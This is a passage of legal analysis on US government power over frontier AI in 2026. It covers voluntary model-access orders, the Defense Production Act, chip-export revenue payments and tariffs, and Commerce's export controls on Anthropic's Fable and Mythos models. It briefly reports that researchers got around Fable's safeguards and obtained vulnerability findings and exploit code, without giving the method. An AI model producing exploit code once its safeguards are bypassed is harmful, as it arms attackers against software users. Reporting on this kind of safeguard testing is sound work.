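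In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump relied in general terms on "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and cited no statute that would let an agency demand a model. He did not need one, because nobody has to take part. The table compares what developers are asked to do under the two orders.

| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
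|---|---|---|
| Statute cited for developers' duties | DPA | None |
| What developers provide | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
| Models covered | Those above a published computing threshold | Those that pass a classified threshold for cyber capabilities |
| Penalty for refusing | Fine or imprisonment under the DPA for a wilful refusal | None stated |
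| Status in December 2026 | Revoked | In force |

The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, because the criteria are secret and the public had no chance to comment on them. Under the order, the label only identifies models that the government would like to see and creates no duty for the developer.

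Under the White House text, the government would get access to a model up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", meaning outside organizations that receive it early. News reports usually describe the 30 days as a period before public release, but the public might get the model much later than 30 days after the government does.

### What section 3(c) prevents

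Under section 3(c) of the June order, nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The NSA therefore could not cite section 3 as its authority for requiring Google to get approval before releasing a model. An official who tried to do so would also be disobeying the President's instructions, which may be a more practical restraint than any court action.

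The restraint in section 3(c) is narrow. It limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so Commerce, for instance, keeps its statutory control over exports. Section 3(c) also lists only requirements to get permission. A separate order that required developers to report test results but let them release the model regardless would not clearly fall within that list.

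The order also doesn't rule out consequences for companies that stay out. Arnold & Porter observe that because the order doesn't address this, agencies could develop incentives for taking part, and that the standards could later become requirements in government purchasing. *Kahn* suggests that such purchasing requirements could be lawful. Carter's wage guidelines were also voluntary, except for companies seeking large federal contracts. Ropes & Gray expect less formal pressure, with others using a voluntary framework to judge companies that stay out once most large developers have joined.

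A developer could not sue simply because an agency had ignored section 3(c), because section 5 includes the usual statement that the order creates no right enforceable against the government. The developer would have to argue that the agency lacked statutory power, and it could make that argument even if section 3(c) did not exist. Trump can also revoke the order, including section 3(c), at any time.

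Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, which took them to 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished it and would meet companies the next day to discuss it, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The best public guide is therefore the order itself, which calls for three things:

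- a way for developers to ask whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model;
- government access to covered models, with protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property;
- a process in which developers and the government together choose the trusted partners.

The missing details matter legally because the confidentiality terms could amount to a contract between a developer and the government. Only the documents that companies sign would show whether they do.

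### Could the Defense Production Act support compulsory testing?

If a president wanted to make testing compulsory without new legislation, the DPA would be the most likely source of power. It has three working parts, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. Title I lets the President make companies accept government contracts and perform them ahead of other work. Title III lets him offer loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and other powers, including the section 705 power to gather information, which Biden's order relied on.

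Most recent uses of the Defense Production Act (DPA) have little to do with information. In October 2026 the administration was putting DPA money into energy projects, including a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier argue against using the Act to compel testing. Ball is a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, and Frazier directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas. They were writing in May, when the administration was considering a review system for new models after Anthropic had limited access to Mythos, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They quickly dismiss two alternatives, the emergency statute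 from the tariff case and the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would be unlikely to accept the stretched reading that either would need.

They take the DPA more seriously but find no provision in it that fits. Title I is about getting companies to fill government contracts, and Title III is about paying for production. They describe Title VII as a mix of provisions for administering the rest of the Act, with a much smaller role than the other two titles. On their reading, Congress meant the information power for finding weak points in supply chains before a war or similar emergency. Handing over a model for vetting would have little direct connection to a particular defence programme.

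Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, had raised a similar objection to Biden's order in testimony to a House subcommittee in March 2024. He saw the order as using a law about wartime production to regulate a technology.

Section 705 is worded more favourably to the government than this account suggests. It lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, and inspect a company's records, premises and "property". The information must be necessary or appropriate to administering the Act, but Congress has expressly said this includes studies of whether American industry can support national defence. It has also defined national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. A model that can break into those systems seems fairly directly connected to that purpose. The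 Institute for Law and AI, which studies how existing law applies to advanced AI, therefore regards the DPA as a promising source of authority for oversight.

How persuasive this is depends on what the government demands. The options run from fairly safe to very doubtful.

A demand for **reports of tests that a company has already run** is close to what section 705 describes and to what BIS does when it surveys manufacturers. Newsroom America lists one such survey under the DPA. It was announced in November 2026 and covers about 500 manufacturers and what is holding back 3D printing in the defence industry. A demand for existing test results would concern a different technology but take much the same form. Ball and Frazier would object that a survey of industry is meant to inform decisions about supply, while continuous reporting on each new model looks like regulation. A court could agree,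 but a challenger would have a harder case than in the challenge to the tariffs, because the statute at least mentions reports.

To get access to a model for testing, the government would have to argue that inspecting "property" includes running software for weeks to see what it can do. That reading is possible, but the surrounding words are about books, records and premises. The 1950 version of the Act also let the President requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A court might therefore be reluctant to find something similar in the power to inspect, although inspecting property is plainly less intrusive than taking it.

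An executive order could require new tests and delay release until the company passes. Section 705 doesn't mention permission to sell a product. After *Learning Resources*, the section would be a poor basis for a licensing system that could hold back one of the country's most valuable products.

The government could also, in theory, use Title I to place a priority order for a developer's help with testing and make the company accept it. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the President must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get it without appreciable hardship in the civilian market. Those conditions suit steel or vaccines better than software, which a developer can copy at almost no cost. The computing power needed to run the software may be scarce, but that would be a weak justification for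 demanding a safety test.

Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary alternative. Developers would give their models to CAISI two or three weeks before general release, and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would use the results to help hospitals, local governments and others prepare. They thought companies would agree because an attack using an untested model would do its developer enormous harm. The June order takes a similar approach but gives the NSA the leading role they proposed for CAISI.

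### Whether the Act is still in force

Under the DPA's sunset clause, most of the Act's powers expire on a fixed date unless Congress extends them. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025.

After that lapse, Congress extended the Act to 30 January 2026 and then to 30 September. The current extension comes from Section 2004 of a stopgap funding law, which replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and it took effect on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The DPA is therefore in force on 5 December 2026 and is due to expire in six days.

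Four sections of the Act have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). They include the basis for CFIUS's reviews of foreign investment and a section on voluntary agreements that can protect companies from antitrust claims. Section 705 is not among them, but it gives the President the power to demand information while the Act is in effect "and for two years thereafter", so the government might argue that it could keep demanding reports after a lapse. The sunset clause makes no exception for section 705, however, and a company with good lawyers would probably contest the demand.

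The DPA Modernization Act, now before Congress, would extend the expiring powers to September 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The bill would also limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, which would make a priority order for AI testing even harder. As of August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Congress could instead add another short extension to a year-end package. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists a further stopgap into early 2027 among the likely outcomes, since government funding runs out on the same day.

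### What Congress's failure to pass a testing law means

On 29 September 2026, the day Trump signed the Accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. A single objection defeats such a request, and Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Reports that the Senate "blocked" the bill are right about the result but may give the wrong impression, because the Senate never voted on it.

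In July, Warner had introduced a different bill that is easy to confuse with this one, the Secure A.I. Development Act. It would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights and operating details at least 21 days before release, and would fine companies that failed to comply at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The bill illustrates what a clear statutory power to compel testing would look like.

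Another attempt had failed two weeks before Warner's. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought unanimous consent for a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that nobody yet understood the technology well enough for so broad a rule, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

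Senate leaders were also negotiating a bipartisan bill. It might have let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan. Trump said at the time that existing authorities already gave the government adequate tools. He may have been right about some prosecutions, but a court would ask which statute he meant. The negotiations had stalled by 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

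If Trump now ordered compulsory testing, opponents could argue that Congress has considered the idea and refused. That would put the order in Jackson's third category, where the President acts against the will of Congress. *Youngstown* gives this argument some support. In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants to stop strikes, and passed the Taft-Hartley Act with a different procedure. Several justices counted this history against Truman.

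But in 1947 Congress not only rejected a proposal but also passed a law that dealt with the same problem in another way. It has passed no comparable law on AI testing, and one senator's objection is poor evidence of what the other 99 wanted. Some may have disliked compulsory testing, while others may have wanted a stronger bill or more time. The Supreme Court warned in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990) that congressional inaction usually supports several equally reasonable conclusions. An order with no statute behind it would therefore fit more naturally in the zone of twilight. That would not help Trump much, since he would still need a constitutional power of his own, and nobody has identified a convincing one.

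The failed bills could do more damage to an order that relied on the DPA. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco under its general power over drugs, partly because Congress had repeatedly rejected bills to give it that power. Congress had also passed several tobacco laws, and it has no such record on frontier models. Still, a judge who already doubted that inspecting "property" included testing a model would notice that senators were trying to create a testing power in 2026.

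The government can reply that Congress approved Biden's use of the DPA to demand AI reports, but the argument is weak. Congress has renewed the act several times since then without changing section 705, and courts sometimes treat renewal as approval of how officials have been using a statute. However, the latest renewal only changed the act's expiration date, as part of a long funding law, and Trump had already revoked Biden's order by then.

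A statute could settle the question either way. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced on 23 July under which developers of the most capable models would publish safety information, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organizations. The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. If Congress passed the bill in that form, a president who then ordered compulsory testing by the NSA would be in a legal position much closer to Truman's, because Congress would have chosen a different way to check the same models.

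## Payments for export licences: the Nvidia and AMD arrangement

Congress has passed no law for or against compulsory AI testing, but it has expressly forbidden the government to charge for export licences. In August 2025 the Trump administration let the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips in China on the understanding that the government would get part of the revenue. The companies agreed, so the main legal question is whether their consent could give officials a power that a statute denies them.

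### From a share of revenue to a tariff

BIS licenses exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind most American controls on commercial technology. In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia in an "is-informed" letter that the company now needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit earlier export limits. In August, BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

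In a filing quoted by Capital Brief, Nvidia said officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies that sell sensitive technology.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200, this time for 25%, and that AMD, Intel and others would get "the same approach". He said the money would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved*. He did not say what the 25% was a percentage of. The White House then said it would collect the money as a tariff when the chips entered the United States from Taiwan, where they are made.

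Two documents put this into effect in January 2026. On 14 January Trump signed Proclamation 11,002, which imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. That section lets the President "adjust the imports" of goods that the Commerce Secretary has found to threaten national security. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups, public bodies and any other use the Secretary decides will strengthen the domestic supply chain.

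The next day BIS published a rule on exports of the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China. BIS had presumed it would refuse such licences, but now considers each application on its merits. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exporters may not reduce the supply to American customers or send China more than half the quantity they ship to those customers, and Chinese buyers must follow compliance procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips, so Taiwanese chips bound for China must first enter the United States, where they become subject to the tariff.

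### A $1 billion order under each version

Suppose a Chinese company orders $1 billion of chips and Nvidia cannot raise the price to cover the government's share.

| Version | Government's share | Who pays, and when | Power claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of revenue, August 2025 | $150 million | Nvidia, presumably after the sale | None published |
| 25% as announced, December 2025 | $250 million, if based on the sale price | Nvidia, at a time the announcement left open | None in the announcement |
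| 25% tariff, January 2026 | $250 million, if the chips enter at a declared value of $1 billion | The importer, when the chips enter the United States | Section 232 |

The amounts owed under the last two rows can differ. Customs officers charge a tariff on the value of goods at import, which normally depends on the sale that brought them into the country. If Nvidia imported the chips at a value of $600 million and sold them on for $1 billion, it would owe $150 million. The tariff is also due before the chips reach China, so the exporter bears the risk that Beijing will turn them away.

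In its quarterly report of August 2026, Nvidia (2026) confirmed that any H200 shipped under the licences was subject to the tariff on entering the United States. It had been unable to pass any of the cost on to its customers and did not expect to. Customs law ordinarily refunds nearly all the duty on goods that are re-exported unused, a relief called drawback, so the arrangement can raise money from chips bound for China only if exporters do not get that refund.

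### What the companies have paid

The 15% arrangement could have raised no more than about $7.5 million from Nvidia by late October 2025. The company had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales by then, according to Game Industry Library (2025). Neither Nvidia nor the government appears to have said publicly whether Nvidia paid.

H200 sales also started slowly, partly because Beijing restricted imports of the chip to encourage Chinese companies to buy domestic ones. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for BIS, told Congress that very few of the chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia reported in August that H200 shipments under the licences made up less than 1% of its quarterly data centre revenue, or under $890 million.

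Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October. If all of those sales were H200s, and Nvidia had imported them at their full sale price, the tariff would have been $600 million. The true figure is probably lower, because the $2.4 billion covers every licensed chip in Nvidia's Hopper series, not just the H200, and the import value may have been well below the sale price.

Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That number is difficult to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips comes to $4,000 each, about a quarter of the price implied by an estimate that HotHardware reported. Any total is a guess until the government publishes what it has collected.

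According to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November 2026 that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but gave no reason. The day before, the administration had tightened its oversight of chip exports to several countries and moved to restrict overseas sales that could give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) mentions no change to the January rule or the tariff, so other exporters can apparently still use the arrangement, although Nvidia, its best-known user, has left it.

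### The ban on licence fees

ECRA provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application (50 U.S.C. § 4815(c)). It has no exception for large sums, national security or voluntary payments. The 15% arrangement looks like a plain breach, since the government approved the licences and expected a share of the sales they allowed.

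The government could argue that the payment was never a condition of the licence. Nvidia's reference to an "expectation" gives this some support, and if the licences contain no payment term, the company could in theory have shipped H20s and kept all the money. But Congress used the phrase "in connection with" in section 4815(c), which is broader than "condition", and Trump himself linked the payment to his approval. Vivian Dong, a former litigator who now works for the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, quotes him as saying that if he was going to approve the sales, he wanted Nvidia's Jensen Huang "to pay us as a country something" (Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*).

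A better argument for the government is that "submission, processing, or consideration" refers to paperwork, so Congress banned application fees but not a charge based on later sales. The words allow this reading, but it would mean Congress forbade BIS to charge $100 for reading an application while leaving it free to charge $150 million for granting one.

Even if a court accepted the narrow reading, BIS would still need a statute that let it collect the money. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), which Dong cites, the Supreme Court read a general law on agency fees as covering only charges for services to the payer, because a wider reading would have let agencies impose taxes. A payment set as a percentage of sales is hard to justify as a charge of that kind, because BIS's work does not increase in proportion to the value of the sale.

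The government might also argue that Nvidia and AMD paid voluntarily. The Commerce Department has statutory power to accept gifts that help its work, but a payment made to get a licence is hard to call a gift. Courts have also long been sceptical of consent given to an official who controls something the payer needs. In *Swift Co. v. United States* (1884), a match manufacturer had for years accepted less than the law entitled it to when it bought tax stamps. The Supreme Court let it recover the difference because its only choice had been to submit to "an illegal exaction" or give up its business. Nvidia was under less pressure, since it could have given up the Chinese market and remained one of the most profitable companies in the world.

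An English case resembles the arrangement more closely. After the First World War, Britain's Food Controller licensed a dairy company to buy milk on condition that it paid him twopence a gallon. The company agreed but later refused to pay. In *Attorney-General v. Wilts United Dairies* (1921), the Court of Appeal held that the charge was a tax Parliament had not authorised, and that the company's written agreement made no difference. The House of Lords upheld the decision the next year. American courts need not follow it, but its reasoning would apply easily to a constitution that gives Congress the power to tax.

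The tariff version is harder to challenge under section 4815(c), because the government can cite a separate statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls it "debatable" whether the tariff is compatible with the fee ban. Opponents can point out that the proclamation and the BIS rule appeared a day apart and cover the same chips. The government can reply that the tariff might also apply to some chips imported for domestic use, and would not apply to chips made in the United States and sold to China. No court appears to have interpreted the ban. The CRS analysis does not address the argument that the companies paid voluntarily.

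### Whether section 232 covers the tariff

Section 232 is a much stronger basis for a tariff than the emergency statute in *Learning Resources*. The Supreme Court held in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976) that section 232's power to adjust imports includes charging fees for import licences. In *Learning Resources*, it contrasted the emergency statute with section 232, which authorises duties.

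This tariff may not adjust imports at all. The Commerce Secretary found that the United States depended too heavily on foreign chips, but the proclamation exempted most, and perhaps all, of the chips that Americans import for their own use. The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips that enter the country for testing and then leave, and taxing those does little to reduce American dependence on Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the administration might be adjusting imports in order to impose tariffs, when the statute allows the reverse. It adds that officials first announced the arrangement four months before the Secretary's report, so the report may have come too late to be the real reason for it.

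Supporters reply that a manufacturer could avoid the tariff by making its China-bound chips in the United States, which is roughly what section 232 is meant to encourage. They can also cite the courts' usual deference to presidents on tariff statutes, though the Supreme Court weakened judicial deference to the executive's reading of statutes in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The research service again calls the question debatable. The exemptions seem to weaken the supporters' case most, because they make it difficult to find any imports that the tariff is meant to reduce.

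### The Export Clause

Even if Congress repealed section 4815(c), it could not authorise a tax on exports. Article I of the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods "exported from any State". In two modern cases, the Supreme Court applied this rule, known as the Export Clause, strictly.

In *United States v. IBM* (1996), IBM had used foreign insurers to cover goods it was shipping to its subsidiaries abroad, and a federal law taxed the premiums at 4%. The tax applied to foreign insurance generally, but the Court held, by six votes to two, that the government could not collect it on policies covering exported goods. The Court refused to overrule *Thames & Mersey Marine Insurance v. United States* (1915), which had treated a tax on insuring exports as a tax on the exports themselves. A tax on goods in export transit is therefore invalid even if it also applies to other goods.

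*United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998) concerned a charge of 0.125% of the value of cargo moved through American ports, which paid for harbour maintenance. The government argued that the charge was a user fee, a payment for services that the Export Clause permits. The Court unanimously rejected that argument for exports. The value of a cargo is a poor measure of how much its owner uses a harbour, since a ship full of shoes needs the same depth of water as an equally heavy ship full of gravel.

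After *U.S. Shoe*, the government could hardly defend either a 15% share of revenue or a 25% tariff as a user fee, because both depend on value rather than on the cost of processing a licence or testing a chip. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration does not appear to have tried this defence.

The government has a better defence against an Export Clause challenge to the H20 payments. Those chips could go straight from Taiwan to China, so an exporter would struggle to show that they were "exported from any State", even though an American company designed them and American law controlled their sale. Dong, who thinks the whole arrangement illegal, acknowledges that some decisions limit the clause to goods shipped from American soil and that the Supreme Court has not settled the matter. The research service's 2025 report raised the clause as a possible problem but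 reached no conclusion, and its 2026 analysis does not discuss this defence.

The administration gave up most of that defence when it routed the H200 through an American laboratory. The clause covers articles exported from a state, wherever they were made, and a chip sent to China from a laboratory in California is exported from California. The government must now argue that the charge is a tariff on the chip's import and therefore not a tax on its export.

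HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* predicted that a tariff on imports would face less legal scrutiny than a cut of export sales. That may be right about the fee ban, but the Congressional Research Service considers it uncertain how a court would rule under the Export Clause. In the government's favour, customs officers collect the money at import, and the taxed chips may not be identical to the exported ones. Against it, the chips would probably not enter the United States without the BIS rule, so a court might regard them as already on their way to China. Trump also described the scheme as "getting 25 percent of the chips in terms of the dollar value".

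Under *IBM*, if a chip is already in export transit when the tariff falls due, it does not help the government that the same tariff applies to some chips for domestic use. The case would depend mainly on when the export journey begins. In *A. G. Spalding & Bros. v. Edwards* (1923), the Supreme Court held that export had begun when a seller handed baseballs and bats to a shipping line for delivery to Venezuela. An H200 licensed for a named Chinese customer before it leaves Taiwan seems at least as committed to its destination, although *Spalding* did not involve goods arriving from a third country.

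### What consent can and cannot do

Nvidia's consent carries limited weight because neither rule protects Nvidia alone. Section 4815(c) limits what officials may charge, and Congress may have had several reasons for this, including keeping revenue out of national security decisions. The Export Clause was part of a bargain between states at the Constitutional Convention, where southern delegates feared that a northern majority would tax their crops. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court let New York challenge a federal law on radioactive waste that the state's officials had supported, because their consent could not enlarge the powers of Congress. Nvidia's consent is similarly unlikely to enlarge the powers of BIS.

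The government's best argument is that nobody has a right to an export licence, so if BIS may refuse one outright, it may also offer one at a price the applicant is willing to pay. The D.C. Circuit accepted similar reasoning about government contracts in *Kahn*, but no statute forbade what Carter did there. The licence payments look more like *Reich*, where Clinton used a broad power to get around a specific statute and lost.

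Consent may still affect who gets money back. A company that pays without protest, or claims a refund too late, can lose its right to a refund even if the charge was unlawful. It is also unsettled whether an exporter can waive the Export Clause in a particular deal. No court has ruled on any version of the arrangement, and the companies that paid have little reason to sue because they might lose their licences even if they won. Congress could intervene instead through H.R. 6875, a House bill that would generally ban licences to export certain chips to China and other named countries unless Congress approved each licence by joint resolution.

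None of this prevents BIS from asking a licence applicant for promises that involve no money. It has long attached conditions to licences, such as limits on who may use the goods, and the buyer checks in the January rule are one example. Section 4815(c) would not stop it from making an AI developer promise better security or more testing in return for permission to export, provided that ECRA covered the export.

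## The 2026 export order on Anthropic's models and the promises that ended it

The Commerce Department obtained promises from Anthropic in June 2026, after using export controls to restrict the company's two newest models. When it lifted the restrictions, it recorded what Anthropic had agreed to do and kept the option of restricting the models again. That gives the promises more weight than the Accord, but only if Commerce had the power to restrict the models, which lawyers still dispute.

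### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

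The two sides disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. According to law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

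Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required the company, until further notice, to get a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's own staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports. Under ECRA, wilfully breaking the export rules carries a prison sentence of up to 20 years.

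The letter imposed a licence requirement for foreigners, though some accounts describe it as a shutdown order. Americans could lawfully have gone on using both models. But Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable with the government before the release and had received approval to deploy it. If so, the approval gave Anthropic no legal protection three days later. Similarly, the farmers in *Merrill* had no legal protection from a local committee's assurance that their reseeded wheat was insured.

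On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos but not on Fable. Anthropic could again supply Mythos without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick already mentioned a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He reserved the right to change the licence requirement and the list of organisations.

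He withdrew the 12 June controls altogether on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day. In the withdrawal letter, which Reuters saw and The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to do three things:

- "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models";
- work diligently with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models";
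- inform the government of any malicious activity.

At the end of the letter he reserved Commerce's right to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to Spencer Fane. The New York Times, which also saw the letter, reported the same commitments and reservation in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, carried by Deccan Herald.

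### The two powers Commerce claimed

An is-informed letter lets BIS immediately impose a licence requirement on one company, without publishing a rule or inviting comments. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. They usually concern particular customers who may be involved in weapons programmes, and a broader public rule often follows, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. No letter before Anthropic's had covered every foreigner in the world.

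One of the two authorities Lutnick cited was section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the part of ECRA that covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The section allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export" (FindLaw's text), so Congress plainly expected Commerce to use letters.

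But the controls must apply to "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, several departments decide together which technologies count, through a process that must include a public comment period. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required steps before it sent the letter and, if not, what allowed it to skip them (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

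Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the interagency process for licences, in which the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications. That may well be right about licences, but it doesn't cover section 4817, under which the departments decide what Commerce may control before anyone applies for a licence.

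The government could argue that an interim control would be useless in an emergency if officials had to finish a public consultation first. It could also point out that BIS asked for comments in 2018 on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI. But the technology must be "identified", and asking the public about AI in general is not the same as identifying Fable, or even large language models, as a controlled technology.

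Lutnick's other source, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), avoids this problem because it requires no earlier identification. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports of any item the regulations cover. To do so, BIS must find an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in one of a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

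Lutnick's letter required a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, so it covered a French hospital and a Canadian law firm as well as the Chinese army. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that public reports about the models' hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. However, Mayer Brown found no precedent for using that worry to justify such a broad requirement.

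The wider reading has some support. The regulation covers "diversion", meaning that goods sold to one user end up with another, and a Chinese intelligence officer could easily open an account through a company in Singapore. If Anthropic could not tell who its users were, a control limited to a few countries might have achieved very little. But the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service that a foreign army might find useful, which is hard to reconcile with a rule about "specific" exports. The argument also explains the ban on foreign customers much better than the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees, whose identities the company knew.

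The facts behind the finding are also unclear. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, and he pointed to CAISI as where Commerce assesses models. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both Fable's launch safeguards and the improved ones, and agreed that they were extremely strong. Both statements could be true if CAISI changed its view after studying the Amazon report, or if officials thought even strong safeguards were not enough.

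### Whether a prompt is an export

Both powers apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers. If an engineer in Toronto asks Fable to check some code, her question travels to a server and the model's answer travels back, but the model itself does not move. Commerce must therefore explain what Anthropic exported to Canada.

Rozenshtein separates three possible answers, and much of the disagreement comes from running them together.

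| What Commerce would be controlling | Whom the control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | Foreign staff who handle them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Certain outputs, such as working exploit code | Foreign users who obtain them | The letter named two models, not a type of output |
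| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service |

The weights are the easiest case. Sending a copy to a data centre abroad would look like an ordinary export. The EAR also cover what lawyers call a deemed export. If a company makes a "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner who is in the United States, the rules count this as exporting it to the foreigner's home country. An Anthropic researcher from India who works directly with the weights could probably fall under that rule. A control on weights alone would not have taken Fable away from the engineer in Toronto, though it might have kept some of Anthropic's own researchers from fixing the safeguards.

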